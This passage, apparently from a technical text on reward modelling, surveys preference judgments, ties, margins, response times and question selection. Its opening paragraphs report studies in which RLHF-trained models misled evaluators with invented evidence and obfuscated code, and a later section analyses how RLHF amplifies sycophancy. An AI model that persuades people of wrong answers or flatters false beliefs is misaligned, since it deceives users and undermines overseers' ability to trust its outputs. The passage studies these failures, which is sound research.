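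The evaluators judged the models' work on 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They judged one output at a time, but one of the reward models was trained on comparisons made by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Another was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the passages. For programming, Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

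| Source of the reward | Evaluators' mistakes, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena comparisons | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy can't explain the rise.

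The evaluators kept trying after the model was trained. They used their full three minutes on the passages, as they had before, and took slightly longer on the programs. Depending on the reward, between 71 and 90 percent of them made more mistakes with the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

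After training on human approval, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with invented evidence that people found more convincing. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the official tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find. Someone comparing the two might well have picked the worse program.

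A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), found that the training software cut off the passages so early that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passages. A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

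Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a reward based on Chatbot Arena comparisons. They used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two rewards.

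The reanalysis leaves little reason to think that ordinary training has effects as large as those in the table. But the evaluators did accept more wrong answers. The setup that caused this was an extreme case of a hidden difference, because the reward model could not distinguish true answers from false ones. When the reward model could check the passage, correctness raised the reward more than persuasiveness did.

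More recent evidence points to the same danger in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that when answers to clinical cases were compared, the winning answers were longer than the losing ones, and higher preference scores went with worse performance on the criteria most important for safety. This was true of both short and long case descriptions. The longer descriptions led to many more inaccurate and harmful answers, but the answers rarely became more cautious. The link between preference and worse safety performance doesn't prove that the judges missed the dangers, because they might have seen them and cared more about something else.

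AI judges can be misled in a similar way. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) gave them pairs of maths answers in which only one was correct. The judges were much more likely to choose the correct answer when it came from the stronger of the two models. The paper suggests that stronger models write more convincingly even when they are wrong.

### When an irrelevant cue decides

People can also use a cue such as length or confidence to choose between options that really are close. Each such choice does the learner almost no harm by itself, but the cue biases all of them in the same direction.

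Suppose the judge's score for an answer is its merit plus a bonus for an irrelevant cue. Among the candidate answers, merit has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the cue has a standard deviation of 1. Both follow bell curves and are unrelated. On average, merit's share of the winner's advantage in judged score is its share of the variance:

merit's share = 0.2² / (0.2² + 1²) = 0.04 / 1.04 ≈ 4%

The other 96 percent of the advantage comes from the cue. Merit's share is smaller when the candidates are closer in merit. It is 50 percent if merit has a standard deviation of 1, 20 percent if the standard deviation is 0.5, and only 1 percent if it is 0.1. A cue that hardly mattered when some answers were good and others terrible can therefore account for most of the advantage once training has made them all about equally good, or if they are all about equally bad.

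When the judge picks the highest score from a larger group, the winner is further above the average candidate. The table shows how far above for each group size.

| Number of candidates | Advantage in judged score | From merit | From the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 1.80 | 0.07 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 0.10 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.31 | 0.13 | 3.18 |

If the cue is harmless, selection still improves the answers a little. But cues often do harm, as when padding wastes the reader's time. In this example, selection makes the answers worse overall if each unit of the cue does more than 0.04 units of harm. If each unit does 0.1 units of harm, picking the best of 2 answers lowers the real value by 0.03 on average, and picking the best of 100 lowers it by 0.15.

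Merit's share stays at 4 percent in every row only because merit and the cue both follow bell curves. When merit has an upper limit and the cue doesn't, merit's share falls as selection becomes stronger. For example, an answer to a factual question can't be more than completely correct, but it can always be longer.

Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 would distort a single choice just as much, but averaging 100 independent judgments of each answer would reduce the noise to 0.1 and raise merit's share to 80 percent. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a cue that every judge favours, and a reward model can learn that cue and apply it to answers no judge has seen.

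A slight bias in the judges can become a large one in the trained system. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Suppose a system agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time, and judges prefer the agreeing answer in 55 percent of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores agreement 0.2 higher than correction.

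In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers have the same score and all correcting answers have another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2β), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original system. If the system agreed half the time before training, it agrees 55 percent of the time when β is 1, as often as the judges prefer the agreeing answer, and 88 percent of the time when β is 10. If it almost never agreed with the false belief at first, its rate of agreement rises by far fewer percentage points.

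Even if judges prefer agreement in most comparisons, training may not increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues show that a few strong preferences for the correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. When training pushes only gently toward higher reward, the effect depends on the average difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers. When it pushes hard, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy.

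To measure how often agreeing with a user's mistake scores higher than correcting it, researchers took a set of questions in which the user suggested something false. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger group made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

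### Do biases grow as the gap shrinks?

A fixed bonus for whichever answer comes first matters most on close pairs, as does a fixed bonus for length. If the bonus is 0.5, moving an answer from second place to first raises its chance of winning from 38 to 62 percent against an equally good rival, but only from 92 to 97 percent against one that is worse by 3. Researchers should therefore expect order to matter more on close pairs, and finding that it does doesn't prove that judges are more biased on those pairs.

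AI judges show the expected pattern. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 AI judges and found that the quality gap between the answers strongly affected how much their order mattered. The length of the material had only a weak effect. An earlier study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), tested for order effects by asking one model the same question twice and having AI judges compare the two similar answers. Most judges favoured the first answer, but they always called a tie when the two answers were identical.

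The pattern was weaker in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society* (2025), which had an AI judge compare research papers. When the papers swapped places, the judge was slightly more likely to stick to its verdict if their review scores were further apart. The study deliberately paired papers of clearly different quality, so it included few of the close pairs where order should matter most.

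Newer AI judges still differ greatly in how often the order of the options affects their verdicts. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons of summaries, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 comparisons, and it had little overall preference for either position. These figures don't separate close pairs from easy ones.

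The most direct evidence on length comes from *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares AI judges with human annotators in several languages. When the annotators called a tie and the AI judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time, ranging from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish. If length had no effect, the figure should have been close to 50 percent, unless the longer answers were slightly better in ways the annotators overlooked. The result shows that length matters in near-ties, but without the same figure for pairs with a clear winner, we can't tell whether it matters more in near-ties.

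The evidence about people is less direct. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that people call more ties when two models are closer in quality (a correlation of −0.575). If they couldn't call a tie, they would have to pick an answer, and irrelevant cues could most easily affect their choice in these close cases. But the study doesn't show which answers they would pick.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) measured the role of length in people's judgments of legal work. People preferred the better answers more often than chance would produce, and about 66 percent of that above-chance preference was associated with length. But the better answers were usually longer, and a good legal answer may need extra space to deal with exceptions, so the paper doesn't call the whole 66 percent a bias. It also doesn't report whether length mattered more on close pairs.

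The arithmetic and the evidence from AI judges both suggest that biases influence judgments most when the options are close. The same is probably true of people, but that still needs a direct test with pairs of known quality.

### The least bad answer

The expected loss counts only mistakes. It compares the option the judge picked with the other option in the pair, so picking the better of two unacceptable answers adds nothing to the loss. A judge who prefers a nearly correct proof to a hopeless one is right, but the learner still receives an invalid proof as its example of the better answer.

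A comparison doesn't show whether the winner is acceptable, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 3 and 0 fit the judge's answers exactly as well as scores of −97 and −100. If a reward model starts by scoring two bad proofs equally and the judge picks A, training raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, just as it would for two excellent proofs.

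This freedom is harmless when a system only has to choose among answers to one question, since adding 100 to every score leaves their order unchanged. It matters when the system could do something else, such as decline to answer or ask for help. If judges never compared declining or asking for help with the bad answers, the scores can't be used to tell reliably when either would be better. Training then moves the system towards the least bad answer it can produce. If both answers explain how to rob a house, the system gets better at giving one kind of harmful answer.

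Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that researchers often treat the chosen answer as desirable, although the data show only that it was preferred to the alternative. They note that the makers of the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset removed pairs that annotators marked as having no valid answer, which hides the problem.

In robotics, comparisons may not fix the zero point of the reward, and this can change what the robot tries to do. If every clip has the same length, adding 1 to the reward for each moment changes no comparison, so a reward that is always positive can fit the judges' answers as well as one that is always negative. The difference matters when a robot can end an attempt early by falling over. It gains by staying up as long as possible if every moment has a positive reward, but it may gain by falling at once if every moment has a negative reward.

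Comparisons between clips of different lengths can show whether a clip's total reward is positive or negative, which comparisons between equally long clips don't. The proof by Skalse and colleagues allows comparisons with an empty clip, in which nothing happens and the total reward is zero. If a judge prefers a clip to the empty one, that indicates the clip's total reward is positive.

Having more candidates doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose only 1 percent of a system's answers to a hard question are acceptable. A batch of 32 answers will contain no acceptable one about 72 percent of the time. If the reward model wrongly approves 5 percent of bad answers, a batch of 32 bad answers has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one that it approves.

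Rho and Lee observed this effect in an experiment with a small language model that continued the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier judged the reviews, and only positive ones counted as acceptable. Its simulated choices, which included rejecting both options, gave the reward model a zero point. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the winners improved, but the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210. The task was artificial and the model tiny, so the exact numbers mean little for a modern chatbot. But a reward model trained only on forced choices lacks even a zero point to check its winners against.

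## Letting judges answer more than "A" or "B"

A judge who picks the less broken of two programs usually knows things the pick doesn't record, such as whether either program works and whether the choice was close. Designers can collect some of this information by adding buttons for "tie", "much better" or "both bad". They can also time each answer, which requires no extra work from the judge. But a reward model can use the extra information only if its formula includes it, and a misinterpreted answer can teach the model something false.

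### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties, because its probabilities for A and B add up to 1. Rao and Kupper extended it to include ties in 1967, and Davidson did so differently in 1970. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind each version in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. In both versions, d stands for rA − rB, the difference between the two scores.

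Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges can't detect small differences. A judge names a winner only if the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold, α:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − α)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + α))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. This amounts to Luce's threshold with noise added.

Davidson wanted the tie option to leave the odds between A and B unchanged, so that A still wins exp(d) times as often as B. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the square root of the two winning probabilities multiplied together:

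P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν exp(−d/2) × P(A wins)

The constant ν controls how common ties are. The table uses α = 1.1 and ν = 1, which make two equal options tie half the time.

| Gap in A's favour | Rao–Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 47.5%, 41.5%, 10.9% | 38.7%, 47.0%, 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0%, 11.4%, 1.6% | 66.8%, 29.8%, 3.3% |

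The choice of formula matters even to a designer who trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because the designer still has to decide how to handle ties. Suppose the true gap is 1. Discarding the ties recovers that gap if judges behave as Davidson supposed, but inflates it to 1.47 if they behave as Rao and Kupper supposed. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option shrinks the gap to 0.5 under Davidson's formula and 0.77 under Rao and Kupper's.

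Forcing a choice causes the same shrinkage if judges guess whenever they would have called a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated its size from Rao and Kupper's formula. If two equal answers would tie two-thirds of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 1 as 0.58 and a gap of 5 as 4.06. The shrinkage never exceeds 0.96 at that tie rate, so small gaps shrink most in proportion.

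Judges may plausibly guess on some pairs. In one example, a user wants help with a running routine, and one reply asks what kind of running interests them while the other asks what kind of program they want. But judges don't always guess. In the kidney study, about 71 percent of the coin flips seemed to replace votes for the majority patient, so a correction that assumed guessing would have been too large.

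### Training on ties

Liu and colleagues tested a correction for the shrinkage on Anthropic-HH, which has no ties, and found modest gains. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it. With a very small model, the correction raised agreement with held-out human choices from 53 percent, barely better than guessing, to 60 percent. With a larger model, one AI judge preferred the corrected model's answers in 56 percent of the comparisons it decided, and another did in 54 percent.

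To get ties to train on, they had two language models judge whether the answers in each pair were "equally good". Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties (0.5 percent) and Qwen2 labeled 3,553 (2.2 percent). Visitors to Chatbot Arena called a tie in about 19 percent of their votes. The datasets differ, and "equally good" might reasonably exclude two answers that are equally bad. Still, a designer who relies on AI labels may end up with very few ties.

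Chen and colleagues made their own ties for a translation task. A language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. When standard DPO treated the higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner, the trained system translated worse than one trained only on clear pairs. With either tie formula, the system trained on both kinds of pairs translated about as well as the one trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the original model.

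Training on ties more clearly improved how the systems scored new pairs. A system trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average score gap of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it often scored one of two nearly equal translations much higher than the other. Training on ties with Rao and Kupper's formula cut the standard deviation to 1.3. The system also identified 72 percent of ties, up from 33 percent, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87 to 75 percent.

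These results count against the common practice of discarding close pairs, which Meta followed when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. A system trained without near-ties has no examples from which to learn to score two options as nearly equal. However, neither study used ties marked by people. Near-ties identified by a machine may be more consistent than those marked by a person, who might press "tie" for several reasons.

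### What a draw says about two chatbots

Draws also affect chatbot ratings. Public contests such as Chatbot Arena usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good, as in chess, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws reveal more about the question than about the models' relative ability. For example, if someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both get it right.

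They replayed about 160,000 contests in order, using four rating systems to predict each result before updating the ratings. Between 30 and 40 percent of the contests were draws. When the systems ignored draws in their updates, their predictions improved by 0.5 to 3 percent on average, even though they still had to predict draws. For example, the accuracy of Elo, the chess rating system, rose from 43.9 to 45.0 percent on contests between chatbots that search the web. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

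GPT-4.1 then rated 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 percent more likely on the easiest questions and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' own ratings hardly affected how often draws occurred, except that they were slightly rarer among the tenth of pairs with the largest gap.

The improvement in prediction is small, and the difficulty ratings came from a model. The share of draws suggests that Tang and colleagues counted "both are bad" votes as draws, since the two kinds of vote together made up about 36 percent of the earlier Arena data. If so, their draws include pairs where both answers succeeded and pairs where both failed.

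The argument applies more to rating models than to training reward models. Two models of very different ability can give the same correct answer to an easy question. Calling that a draw is misleading about the models' relative ability, but it is still accurate training data for a reward model, which learns from the answers.

### How much better?

A judge who prefers A can also say how strongly. The simplest way to use this is the margin loss, a version of which Meta used for Llama 2's reward models:

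loss = −log σ(rA − rB − m)

Here A is the preferred answer, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and m is a margin that the designer sets higher for stronger preferences. When m is 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The margin keeps training from tapering off too early. When A already scores 3 points above B, an ordinary "A" hardly changes the scores, because the model already gave that verdict a probability of 95 percent. If the judge says "much better" and m is 3, training pushes the scores apart about ten times as hard. A fixed margin gives Rao and Kupper's formula for a win, with m as the threshold. But the margin loss has no matching term for ties, so it doesn't keep the scores of similar answers close.

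The margin does harm when ratings are unreliable. If A scores 3 points above B and the judge wrongly marks B as "much better", the penalty is 6.0 with a margin of 3 and 3.0 without one. The margin also does harm when judges exaggerate. When people judged answers that drew on stored facts about them, they failed to repeat about a quarter of the preferences they had called "much better". Many of those pairs were presumably close, and a margin would have pushed their scores apart. People also use the words differently, so one judge's "slightly better" may be another's "much better".

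*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing one person's scale with another's. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from strongest preference to weakest and trains the reward model so that the gaps between its scores for the two answers follow the same order. The probability that a comparison with gap s ranks first in its list is exp(s) divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(s) over the whole list. The 1 represents a dummy entry with a gap of 0. This entry belongs at the bottom of the list, so training pushes each preferred answer's score above its rival's. For a list of one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

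They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgments per pair. The crowdworkers marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these marks raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking pairs by how far the four judgments agreed raised the score by 3 points and matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs.

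Agreement among annotators probably worked better because it averages out some of the noise in a single person's rating. But it requires several annotators per pair, and a bias they share will look like a strong preference.

The experiment also included a control with random strength rankings. Even these improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs over the main baseline, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. A better score on held-out pairs therefore doesn't prove that judges' strength ratings contain information. The random rankings gave no such advantage on RewardBench 2.

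### A zero point for bad answers

Neither ties nor strength ratings show whether an answer is any good. A judge can call one failed proof "much better" than another. To give the scores a zero point, a designer can add an outside option, meaning something the system could do instead of giving either answer, such as declining or passing the request to a person. If the outside option has a fixed score of 0, the formulas become:

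P(A) = exp(rA) / (1 + exp(rA) + exp(rB))

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(rA) + exp(rB))

The table applies them to a good pair and a bad pair with the same gap.

| Scores of A and B | Picks A | Picks B | Picks neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% |

If judges had to choose A or B, both pairs would split 73 to 27, and the reward model couldn't distinguish the pairs. The "neither" answers show whether the scores are above or below zero, while the ratio of A to B answers still gives the gap between the two scores.

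This formula predicts that a judge offered a single answer with a score of −1 will reject it 73 percent of the time. If the judge sees two identical copies of that answer, the predicted chance of rejecting both falls to 58 percent, although a second copy gives the judge no reason to be more lenient. A judge who presses "neither" also doesn't rank the two answers, so the reward model learns little about which failure is worse.

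Asking two questions avoids both problems. The judge first says which answer is better and then whether that answer is good enough to use. The first reply trains the gap between the scores, as usual, and the second trains their level, with the probability of "yes" set to σ(r), where r is the better answer's score. For the two proofs about odd numbers, the judge would reply "A" and "no". The reward model could then score them at −1 and −4, which records that A's proof is better and that neither is acceptable.

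Rho and Lee's reward model for film reviews learned its zero point from simulated rejections of both options, but HelpSteer3-Preference discarded the "neither" annotations that would have helped to set one. KTO, a 2024 relative of DPO, learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs.

A zero point based on "good enough" moves as people's standards change. Visitors to Chatbot Arena became pickier during 2024, so a reward model trained on the whole year's votes would mix several standards. Using a specific response as the zero point is steadier. For example, if judges compare each answer about robbing a house with a plain refusal, they will presumably prefer the refusal however their standards change, which puts both answers below zero.

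A judge who can't follow two correct proofs may press the "both bad" button out of frustration, which trains the reward model to score difficult proofs low. A separate "can't judge" button would let the designer leave those comparisons out of the training data.

### Slow answers

The drift-diffusion model predicts that judges answer more slowly when the two options are closer. In the earlier example, a judge takes 4 seconds on average over an exact tie, and the table extends that example to a gap of 8.

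| Gap | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 3.9 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 3.7 seconds |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.9 seconds |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.0 seconds |

Response times are most useful at the bottom of the table. Telling a gap of 4 from a gap of 8 would take hundreds of choices, but only about 20 response times for each gap. At the top, the times are nearly the same, and choices are more informative. A single slow answer is still weak evidence. For an exact tie, the model predicts response times with a standard deviation of 3.3 seconds, so this judge will settle many ties quickly.

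Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, combine the two signals in a ratio. They count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. Under the drift-diffusion model, this ratio is proportional to the gap. For the judge in the table, it is 0.125 at a gap of 1, 0.5 at a gap of 4 and 1.0 at a gap of 8.

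To test the ratio, they fitted the model to participants in three earlier experiments and used it to simulate more answers. A program had a fixed amount of each simulated person's time to find that person's favourite option. It made fewer errors when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone. As their theory predicted, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. But the simulated answers came from the same drift-diffusion model that the method relies on, so the test favoured the method.

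Response times can also reveal that a minority feels more strongly than the majority. If 80 percent of judges prefer A by 1 and the other 20 percent prefer B by 6, B is better by 0.4 on average, but A wins 59 percent of the votes. On the timing scale above, the judges who prefer B answer faster, taking 1.3 seconds on average compared with 3.7 for the rest.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if every judge is anonymous and answers only once. They tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people had made between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. It scored 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for choices alone, on a scale where 1 means the estimated preferences point in exactly the right direction. The estimate from choices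 alone was already nearly right, so there was little to gain on this dataset.

The proof assumes that all judges are equally cautious, because otherwise someone who is slow by temperament would seem to have weak preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a related result for reward models that adapt to a new type of judge from a few examples. A-or-B labels alone can't enable these models to adapt to every type of judge, but adding response times can, again if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

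Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times did not improve the reward model on MultiPref, a set of real comparisons of chatbot answers, although simulated times had worked well. They used the times to rank the comparisons, grouping them by annotator and by length of text so that slow readers and long answers wouldn't distort the order. One likely reason for the failure is that annotators also had to rate and justify their preferences, and the recorded times included that work.

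Reading time is a more general obstacle. At four words a second, an extra 50-word paragraph adds about 12 seconds, while the gap between the answers might change the decision time by only two or three. People also decide more slowly when the options are poor overall. A bored contractor who clicks immediately without reading would seem to have a very strong preference. Echenique and colleagues want future projects to record response times, which the standard datasets mostly lack. Recording them would take little effort, but they would need careful cleaning to be useful for chatbot answers.

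### An easy way out

People may use extra options to avoid thinking. Pressing "tie" takes less effort than working out which of two long answers has the worse mistake, and a contractor paid per comparison earns the same either way.

Survey researchers have long had the same worry about "don't know" options. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues analysed nine experiments in household surveys that offered some people a "no opinion" option and withheld it from others. People chose the option more often if they had less education, had put little effort into the survey, or had reached its later questions. Answers were no less consistent over time when the option was left out. So some of the people who chose it probably had opinions they would have given if pressed.

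Unlike people answering a survey, judges comparing chatbot answers have the material on screen and may do hundreds of comparisons. That could make them more tempted to say they are undecided just to save effort. Flanigan and Si's simulations favoured letting undecided judges say so, but their simulated judges never claimed to be undecided out of laziness.

The damage depends on what the designer does with the ties. Suppose a judge presses "tie" on a random fifth of all pairs to save effort. If the designer counts each tie as half a vote for each option, a true gap of 3 shrinks to 1.8. Dropping the ties loses data but doesn't distort the estimate. But when the ties are real near-ties, dropping them removes the pairs that would have taught the model to score similar answers alike.

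To tell lazy ties from real ones, designers can include some pairs with an obvious winner, since a judge who calls those tied isn't paying attention. They can also follow every "tie" by asking which answer the judge would pick if they had to. Choosing "tie" then saves no time, and the designer records both the tie and the forced choice. If judges pick the better answer about as often as the worse one over many tied pairs, their forced choices were guesses.

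### AI judges and "none of the above"

AI judges don't get tired, but they have the opposite fault of choosing a winner when they should reject every option. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three other models on problems with checkable answers. Newer versions have since overtaken all four models. In one problem, two groups of people rank each other, and the model has to pair them off so that no two people would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. When people can rank others as equal, stricter versions of this requirement are sometimes impossible to meet.

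In the part most like judging, each model had to pick a solution that met the strict requirement from a list of four or five. Some versions of the question also offered "none of the above". No model chose that option when the list included a valid solution, but the models also chose it too rarely when the list didn't. Nearly all their wrong picks met a weaker version of the requirement, so they were choosing the solution that came closest. The model that picked the "less wrong" of two failed maths solutions may have been doing something similar.

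When the models had to produce a solution themselves, they erred in the other direction. Being allowed to answer that none existed helped them recognise impossible problems, but they then also gave up on solvable ones. A designer therefore can't correct for the fault by assuming that models always avoid the "none" answer.

Hosseini and colleagues also asked models which of two bundles of items a person would prefer, given only the person's ranking of the single items. The ranking often doesn't settle the question, but the models almost always answered anyway, favouring the bundle with the best single item even if it contained one item and the other twenty. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as a choice helped on some tasks, but on another kind of question it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose it even when the answer was clear.

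Matching problems are very different from chatbot answers, and newer models may do better. A designer can test a particular AI judge on a mix of pairs, some in which both answers contain a known serious error and some in which one answer is sound, and count how often it chooses "both bad" for each kind.

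## Choosing which pairs to ask about and how far to trust the answers

A learner with a limited number of questions should ask about pairs it can't yet rank, but people often can't rank those pairs either. A reward model may give two clips almost the same score because it hasn't learned enough, or because the clips are almost the same.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. At the start, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be ideal. The robot shows one reach at 4.9 metres per second and another at 5.1, because the answer would rule out half the range, but the owner can't see any difference between them.

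A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second would also split the range at 5, the point halfway between them, and most owners could answer it.

### How two identical clips can win

Volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions in robotics at the time, can't tell these two questions apart. It looks for the question that should rule out the most possibilities. With two options, its score works out as:

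score = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

P(A) is the probability that the person answers A, averaged over everything they might want. The score is highest, at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. Two identical clips reach that maximum because a person forced to choose between them will guess. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher, even though the answer teaches the robot nothing. They explain that the rule worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to stop at a more useful one.

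They recommend choosing by information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what the person wanted

The second quantity is the person's own uncertainty, and subtracting it penalises questions that are hard to answer. The table gives uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Its figures are based on the assumption that each metre per second away from the ideal speed lowers a clip's value by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

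| Question | Volume removal score | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.24 bits | 0.76 bits |

By this measure, asking about 2 and 8 is worth roughly 100 times as much as asking about 4.9 and 5.1.

In a user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 people answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In both simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. With simulated people, however, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than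 choosing questions at random, so part of its advantage is due to volume removal's poor performance.

The rule also needs an accurate model of the judge. Bıyık and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats a question as hard only when the two options are close in value. If people also misjudge pairs because both options are bad, a robot using this rule will overestimate how much it can learn from those pairs.

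### Exploring before asking

A robot that has learned nothing yet moves at random, so the first clips it can show are all much the same. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, argue that people would find such clips hard to judge. They therefore let the robot explore by itself for its first 10,000 steps. During that time it earns a reward for reaching positions far from those it has already visited:

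exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest position visited so far)

The robot doesn't learn the task by exploring this way, but it produces more varied clips. Exploration may therefore help more when two clips are nearly tied than when both are bad, because two clips can look different and still both show the robot failing.

In an experiment with the Quadruped and 1,400 answers, exploring first made learning faster and the final walk better. But a program with access to the hidden score gave those answers, and it can rank two clips of random flailing as easily as any others, so the benefit can't have come from easier judging. It may have come from the wider range of positions the reward model saw. The experiment doesn't test whether exploration makes judging easier for people.

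The same problem affects the paper's evidence on choosing questions. Lee and colleagues tried asking about the pairs for which the reward model's prediction was closest to 50–50, which amounts to using information gain without subtracting the person's uncertainty. This beat random selection on Quadruped, though not on two easier robots. But the judge never found a question hard, so these results can't show the downside of asking hard ones.

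### Learning which pairs a judge can separate

Another common rule, which Christiano and colleagues used, is to ask about the pairs on which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differ most. *CLARIFY* measured how many of the chosen pairs contained clips that a simulated judge could tell apart. This judge skipped any pair whose scores differed by less than half the average score for a clip of that length.

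| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Standard baseline | Chosen by CLARIFY's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 32% | 47% | 76% |
| Hammering a nail | 13% | 50% | 63% |
| Sweeping an object into place | 26% | 37% | 69% |
| Walking | 16% | 36% | 47% |

Choosing by disagreement produced the fewest usable answers on every task. CLARIFY's method learns from the judge's skips which pairs to avoid, and works with a fixed collection of recorded behaviour:

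1. The judge compares a first batch of random pairs, either picking a clip or answering that the two are too similar.
2. A neural network turns each clip into a point in space. Training moves two points apart if the judge could separate the clips and together if the judge couldn't.
3. A second training goal places winning clips near other winners and losing clips near other losers. Without it, the network can put all similar clips on a single point, because the first goal ignores which clip won.
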